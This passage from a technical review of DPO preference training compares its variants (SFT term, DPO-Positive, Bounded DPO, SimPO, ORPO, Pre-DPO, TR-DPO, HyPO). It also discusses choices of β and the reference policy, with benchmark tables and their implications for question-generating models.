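| Bounded DPO | 0.693 | 0.570 | 0.761 |

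All three alternatives make the displaced generator worse than the starting one, which plain DPO does not.

The SFT term fixes displacement most directly, but it can dominate training. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, it initially pushes up the probability of the chosen output 20 times as strongly as the DPO term does, and the ratio grows as the margin widens. In Cho and colleagues' 100-pass experiment, the SFT term drove the probability of the chosen outputs towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference policy. It also makes the quality of the chosen outputs matter more. A strong SFT term would probably have spoiled Geng and colleagues' gains from weak pairs by teaching the generator to imitate the weak responses.

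DPO-Positive is less restrictive, because its penalty disappears once the chosen output regains its original probability. After that, the generator can still lower the loss by pushing the rejected output's probability towards zero, without making the chosen output any more likely. In a small simulation by Cho and colleagues, some outputs that appeared in no pair gained probability under both DPO-Positive and plain DPO.

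Bounded DPO guarantees that, for a single pair, the chosen output keeps at least half its original probability, provided the loss falls at every step. However, the model learns less from rejected outputs, which are the reason for using preference pairs.

The practical differences are small. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with each method and tested them on IFEval and GSM8K.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
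|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Their own method scored highest each time, but it beat plain DPO by at most 2.5 points, and they ran each setting only once. Protecting the chosen output's likelihood didn't reliably help, since the SFT term lowered the GSM8K score and DPO-Positive slightly lowered the larger model's IFEval score.

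### When displacement is harmless

Chosen outputs can be expected to become somewhat less likely even when training goes well. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument for this that Rafailov and other researchers made in 2024. Developers often run SFT on the chosen outputs first, so the reference policy already resembles the distribution of those outputs. If it matched that distribution exactly, the average log-ratio between the generator and the reference policy over the chosen outputs would be −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Any movement away from the reference policy would then lower the chosen outputs' average log-probability.

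Suppose A and B are each the chosen output half the time, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and A is better. A generator that moves to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B has improved. But the log-probability of A has risen by 0.47 and that of B has fallen by 0.92, so the average log-probability of the chosen outputs has fallen by 0.22.

This can't explain every case, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not been through SFT. The fall is also not inevitable in practice, since the chosen outputs became more likely when the two outputs in each pair were different enough.

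The harm from displacement depends largely on how many good outputs exist. A request for a poem has many good answers, so probability that leaves one may well move to another. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, and Razin and colleagues note that almost any displacement there is harmful. They consider displacement often benign in general chat training, where DPO has improved many models.

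### Questions edited from one another

None of these experiments trained a question generator, so applying their results to edited questions is an inference. ALFA and ScaleQuest both paired questions with rewrites of them. Such pairs often share most of their words and probably have similar hidden vectors. ALFA's pairs were also off-policy, so the generator may have assigned low probability to many of the rejected questions even before training, which would strengthen the squeezing effect.

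If probability does move, the vector example suggests it could overshoot the preferred output. A question about a family history of breast cancer is more specific than one about cancer in the family. Training a model to prefer the first could favour even more specific questions, including ones too narrow to be useful. Geng and colleagues saw something similar when training on a preference for three headings over two produced a model that wrote 81.

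Edited pairs also have an advantage, because the two questions differ in little besides the edit. *DCRM* (2025) rates pairs more highly when the outputs differ greatly in quality but are close in wording and in probability under the reference policy. Replacing edited pairs with pairs of very different questions would reduce the risk of displacement but might teach the generator irrelevant differences in length or style.

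*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes a compromise for reasoning text. The input ends just before the first mistake, and the pair contains only the corrected passage and the original one. This removes the shared text after the edit, but the paper uses the corrections for SFT and leaves a comparison with DPO to future work.

The question studies are fairly reassuring, because ScaleQuest's problems and ALFA's questions both improved after preference training. Any drop in the chosen questions' probabilities didn't cancel those gains. A developer can check for similar gains by sampling and judging new questions during training, especially if the log-probability of the chosen questions starts to fall.

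## Choosing the reference policy and how tightly to hold to it

The DPO loss contains a reference policy and a setting β, along with the preference pairs. Developers often keep the usual choices of a copy of the starting generator as the reference and 0.1 for β. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied both on chat models and found better choices, which differed between models.

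### How results change with β

The researchers started from two 7-billion-parameter models that had been through SFT but no preference training. One was built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tülu 2, on Llama 2. They trained each for up to three passes through 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and how often each model gave the chosen output a higher probability than the rejected one on held-out pairs.

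| β | Mistral score | Tülu 2 score | Mistral, chosen more probable | Tülu 2, chosen more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate text | 70.4% | 68.0% |

Mistral and Tülu 2 both did best with a β well below 0.1, but at 0.01, where Mistral scored highest, Tülu 2 did worse than before training. A smaller Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters did best at 0.02 and broke down at 0.001.

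Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, put the standard deviation of similar scores at about 0.8 points, so Mistral's results at 0.02 and 0.01 are effectively equal. The evidence is also narrow, because Liu and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters and relied mainly on one benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge.

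The last two columns show that DPO can have little effect on which output in a pair is more probable. At β = 0.1, Mistral's implicit reward was higher for the chosen output in 72% of the pairs, but the chosen output was more probable in only half of the pairs. Lowering β raised that second share, but the score fell at β = 0.005, where the share was highest.

One reason may be that a small β allowed extreme changes to a few tokens. The KL penalty applies to whole outputs, so it does little to stop this. Among common tokens, the end-of-text marker lost the most probability, and it lost more when β was smaller. Mistral's average output grew from 205 tokens before DPO to 359 at β = 0.01.

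### Why a larger β both pushes and holds

A larger β holds the generator closer to the reference policy, but β also multiplies the DPO gradient. Each pair's gradient is scaled by β times the pair's weight, which starts at 0.5. The table shows how this scaling factor changes as training raises the log-probability of the preferred output relative to that of the rejected one.

| Change in the gap since the start | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.01 |
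|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

The push at β = 0.1 is ten times as strong at first as at β = 0.01, but it soon almost disappears. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected output a log-probability 50 higher than the chosen one. The gap must change by 50 before the generator assigns the two equal probability. By then, the push at β = 0.1 has almost gone, while at β = 0.01 it still has three quarters of its original strength. This helps explain why only the smaller values of β reversed many of the model's original rankings.

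The strong initial push matters less in practice than it appears from the table. AdamW, a common optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels much of the effect of a constant factor such as β.

These two effects can cause confusion when comparing papers. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) describes a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure", but in the RLHF objective a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. The description fits the size of the first gradients, but not the optimum that training moves towards.

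### A sensitive range and path dependence

Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter base models at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. The runs lasted only 200 steps, with four pairs per step. The tests were 14 small probes comparing the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers.

Mistral 7B favoured the right answers on the three logic probes, on average, only at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, but not at 0.009, and around this range the result could flip with the random seed. Qwen 1.5 changed smoothly with β. Llama 2 never favoured the right answers on average, and its logic scores were lower in runs that ended with a larger DPO margin (a correlation of −0.91). A developer who chose β by the size of the margin would therefore have picked one of the worst settings for logic.

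The study also tested whether it matters how training reaches a given β. Some Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, while others trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then another 200 at 0.01. The scores are averages over five seeds, and higher is better.

| Probes | 0.01 throughout | 0.02, then 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 |

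Pollanen concludes that time at a higher β causes damage that lowering β does not repair. But the runs that started at 0.02 also trained for twice as long, and Pollanen did not compare them with 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could account for some or all of the difference. The probes are also noisy. At β = 0.01, the score for resisting false claims was +1.25 in the original sweep but averaged −0.75 here, which is a good reason to repeat runs with several seeds. The study is weak evidence that lowering β during training is harmful in general.

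### Training without a reference policy

Removing the reference policy from the DPO loss leaves a margin of

β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x)

Liu and colleagues proved that if the reference assigns every output the same probability, DPO's objective is to maximise reward plus β times the entropy of the generator's outputs. This objective still rewards variety, but it no longer favours text that an SFT model would write.

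Mistral trained with this loss and a separately tuned β scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its outputs averaged 745 tokens. Another version used a reference that ignored the input, taking the probability the SFT model gave to the output on its own. It scored 13.63, with outputs averaging 389 tokens. In this comparison, the usual reference was the best of the three.

Successful reference-free methods add something else in its place. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token, and require the chosen output to win by a target amount γ:

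L_SimPO = −average of log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an output. Suppose the chosen output has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −40, while the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30. The rejected output is more probable overall, but the chosen one is more probable per token, at −1 compared with −1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression inside σ is −2 + 3 − 1 = 0. The scaled difference between the outputs exactly equals the target γ, but the weight is still 0.5, so training continues to widen the difference.

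Averaging over tokens reduces the effect of output length, as the reference policy does in DPO. Long outputs have low probabilities under both the generator and the reference, so much of the effect of length cancels in DPO's implicit reward. The target γ acts like a reference policy that favours the chosen output by the same amount in every pair. *RainbowPO* (2024) calls this a "home advantage".

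Meng and colleagues removed each part of SimPO in turn and found that averaging over length mattered most. With a Mistral SFT model, SimPO scored 21.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 15.1. SimPO's score fell to 16.8 without γ and to 11.9 without the averaging, and in the second case the model wrote long, repetitive text.

SimPO has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues found that a low learning rate and varied training data kept the model reasonably close to its starting point in their experiments, but they acknowledge that a generator could in principle reach a low loss while its outputs got worse.

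*ORPO* (2024) combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Let p be the exponential of an output's average log-probability per token, which lies between 0 and 1. The loss is

L_ORPO = −average of [ log p(y_w) + λ log σ( log (p(y_w) / (1 − p(y_w))) − log (p(y_l) / (1 − p(y_l))) ) ]

The first term is SFT on the chosen output. It replaces the reference policy as the anchor, and λ sets the strength of the preference term.

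The preference term compares odds rather than probabilities because this suppresses the rejected output less severely. If the chosen output has a probability of 0.5, the rejected output's probability must be 0.27 for a difference of 1 in log-odds, but 0.18 for the same difference in log-probability.

It is unclear whether DPO or a reference-free method is better. Liu and colleagues report that their DPO model with a tuned β beat ORPO's published score of 14.7, but they did not test SimPO. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO by 4 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their model settings.

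*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer models. When they trained SFT models on stored UltraFeedback responses, SimPO beat DPO, by almost 10 points for Qwen2.5 7B. DPO was slightly ahead when they trained finished chat models on the models' own outputs. They suggest this is because the two outputs in each of those pairs were closer in length, which would reduce the benefit of averaging over tokens.

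SimPO also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. These savings matter less if a developer computes the reference log-probabilities in advance.

### A stronger model as the reference

The reference policy can be a different model from the starting generator. Liu and colleagues used two better chat models as references, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best result across several values of β for each combination.

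| Generator | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama 3 was the worse reference for Mistral, despite being much stronger. The researchers suggest that a reference has to be compatible with the generator, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. Mistral Instruct comes from the same base model as the Mistral generator, and Tülu 2 comes from Llama 2, an earlier model in the Llama family. Llama 3 and Tülu 2 tokenise text differently, but this is not a problem because DPO needs only the probability of each whole output.

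Four combinations are weak evidence for a rule about compatibility, and Tülu 2's gain of 0.7 points could be due to chance. Mistral's 4-point gain is more convincing, but it may have little to do with the preference labels. The best β was 1, and even at 10 the model scored 18.74. With β that high, training on a pair nearly stops once the generator prefers the chosen output slightly more than the reference does. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning the reference's own preferences. The generator also scored just below Mistral Instruct, which a developer could have used instead.

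### Pre-DPO

Pre-DPO gets a better reference without an external model. Developers first train the generator with DPO or SimPO, then return to the original generator and train it on the same pairs, using the newly trained model as the reference.

The new reference changes the weights on the pairs. Suppose the trained model's log-probability gap is 20 wider than the original generator's on one pair and 20 narrower on another. With β = 0.05, the first pair starts the second run with a weight of 0.73 and the other with 0.27, whereas in ordinary DPO both start at 0.5. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the first run learned. This could reduce the influence of mislabelled pairs, but also of correctly labelled pairs that are hard to learn.

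Pan and colleagues checked that the benefit wasn't just due to the extra training. These are AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Starting model | DPO, one pass | DPO, two passes | Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT on public data | 10.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Finished chat model | 36.3 | 35.2 | 39.3 |

Across all the models tested, Pre-DPO improved on DPO or SimPO by an average of 2.5 points. It was less reliable in a test that split the preference data in half. On one half, a reference trained on the same pairs raised the score from 11.6 to 13.9, but on the other it raised the score only from 13.9 to 14.1.

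Liu and colleagues had already tried something very similar, using their best DPO model, which scored 16.24, as the reference for a new run from the original Mistral. The new model scored 16.75 at β = 1, but below 16.24 at the other four values they tested. Pan and colleagues found that Pre-DPO usually needed a larger β than DPO, so a developer who changes the reference should tune β again.

### Updating the reference during training

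Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference policy as training proceeds, a method they call TR-DPO. In a hard update, the current generator replaces the reference every τ steps. In a soft update, the reference's parameters move part of the way towards the generator's after every step:

new reference = α × generator + (1 − α) × old reference

A hard update resets every margin to zero. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.047, and the update returns it to 0.5. The researchers hoped this would help training reverse a fall in the probability of the chosen outputs.

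Soft updates can make the reference follow the generator very closely. With α = 0.6, 60% of the reference comes from the latest generator and another 24% from the one a step earlier. The margins then stay close to zero and the gradient weights close to 0.5, so the learning rate and the length of training largely determine how far the generator moves.

With Llama 3 8B after SFT, soft updates scored 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and hard updates scored 27.7, compared with 18.2 for DPO. However, the DPO figure came from Meng and colleagues, whose SFT model started with a lower score (6.2, compared with 8.5). The gains for the finished chat model were smaller, about 3 points, and that comparison also used different training pairs.

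*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more useful comparison, in which TR-DPO beat DPO for all four models, by 1.4 to 7.5 points. Results on the older Pythia models were mixed. In six comparisons on dialogues and summaries, hard updates beat DPO in five and soft updates beat it in three.

Updating the reference also lets the generator move further from the original model. In the earlier example with two outputs and rewards of 2 and 1, the optimal generator at β = 1 gives the better output a probability of 0.73. If that generator becomes the new reference and training reaches the optimum again, the probability rises to 0.88, then to 0.95 after another round. After ten rounds in total it is above 0.9999, the same as after one round with β = 0.1.

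In theory, then, repeatedly updating the reference has the same optimum as using a smaller β. But Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering β alone did not match TR-DPO's results. At the same large KL divergence from the SFT model, TR-DPO's outputs scored higher for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. Since real runs stop long before the optimum, the advantage must come from how the updates affect the model during training.

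*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers repeatedly update the reference and collect new pairs from the current generator. The analysis mainly concerns IPO, with similar results for DPO. If the preferences form a consistent ranking and the reference is always the latest generator, the probability eventually concentrates on a single output. If the preferences are circular, the generator can keep shifting from one favoured output to another without settling.

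Mixing the original reference back in limits the concentration. Suppose the log-probabilities of each new reference, before normalisation, are 90% those of the current generator plus 10% those of the original. In the two-output example, the log-odds of the better output then approach 10 instead of growing without limit. That is still a probability above 0.9999, so a small share of the original reference does little to preserve variety. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping a larger share, making smaller updates and using some data from other sources. Their β is the inverse of the usual one, so their advice to reduce β means holding more tightly to the reference.

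### HyPO

The DPO margin can be positive while the generator still assigns the rejected output a higher probability than the chosen one. For example, this happens if the reference gives the rejected output a log-probability 2 higher and training reduces the difference to 1.

Yuan and colleagues propose a small change, called HyPO, which uses the reference only when it favours the chosen output. Let Δ be the log-probability of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. The loss is

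L_HyPO = −average of log σ( β × (Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref)) )

In the example, Δ_ref is −2 and Δ_θ is −1. The table gives the results for β = 1.

| | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1 − (−2) = 1 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Weight | 0.27 | 0.73 |

HyPO therefore keeps giving the pair a large weight until the chosen output becomes the more probable one. If the reference had favoured the chosen output by 2 in log-probability, the two losses would be identical. At β = 0.1, the weights in the example would be 0.475 and 0.525, so the change has a large effect only when the differences in log-probability are large.

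Yuan and colleagues found that even a Llama 3 model already trained with SimPO gave the rejected output a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, so a better reference alone doesn't remove the problem.

With identical settings, HyPO won 55.9% of comparisons with DPO, as judged by GPT-4 rather than people. The main results are stronger, with Llama 3 8B after SFT scoring 34.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.3 for DPO. But that version of HyPO also used a model trained with SimPO as the reference and added a fixed target margin. Across four scores for two Llama 3 models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, and the change to the loss accounted for 4.7 of them.

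HyPO can do harm when a label is wrong. If the reference rightly prefers the output marked as rejected, DPO's push towards the worse output fades as the generator moves away from the reference, while HyPO's push continues.

The reference may also appear to prefer the rejected output just because it is shorter, and HyPO doesn't adjust for length. With one Mistral chat model, HyPO raised the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 16.5 points but the length-controlled rate by only 3.8, which suggests that longer responses explain much of the gain.

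### Settings in the question-generation studies

The studies of question generators mostly followed the usual practice of using the same model as DPO's starting point and its reference. For exam questions, mathematics problems, clarifying questions, questions about bugs and the mathematics tutor, this was a model already trained for the task with SFT. For the 20 Questions player and the teacher in Montessori-Instruct, it was an existing chat model.

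Several of these studies used the common β of 0.1. Only ALFA, the medical study, reported comparing β values, and the choice made little difference. None of the studies reported comparing reference policies.

The chat experiments suggest that 0.1 may not be the best value for a question generator, but they don't show which value would be. The best setting differed even between two chat models of the same size trained on the same pairs. A developer could train with a few values, sample questions from each model and judge those questions directly.

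Such a test should check output length in particular. If a small β made the end marker much less likely, as it did in the chat models, a generator like ScaleQuest's could start solving the problems it writes instead of stopping after each one.
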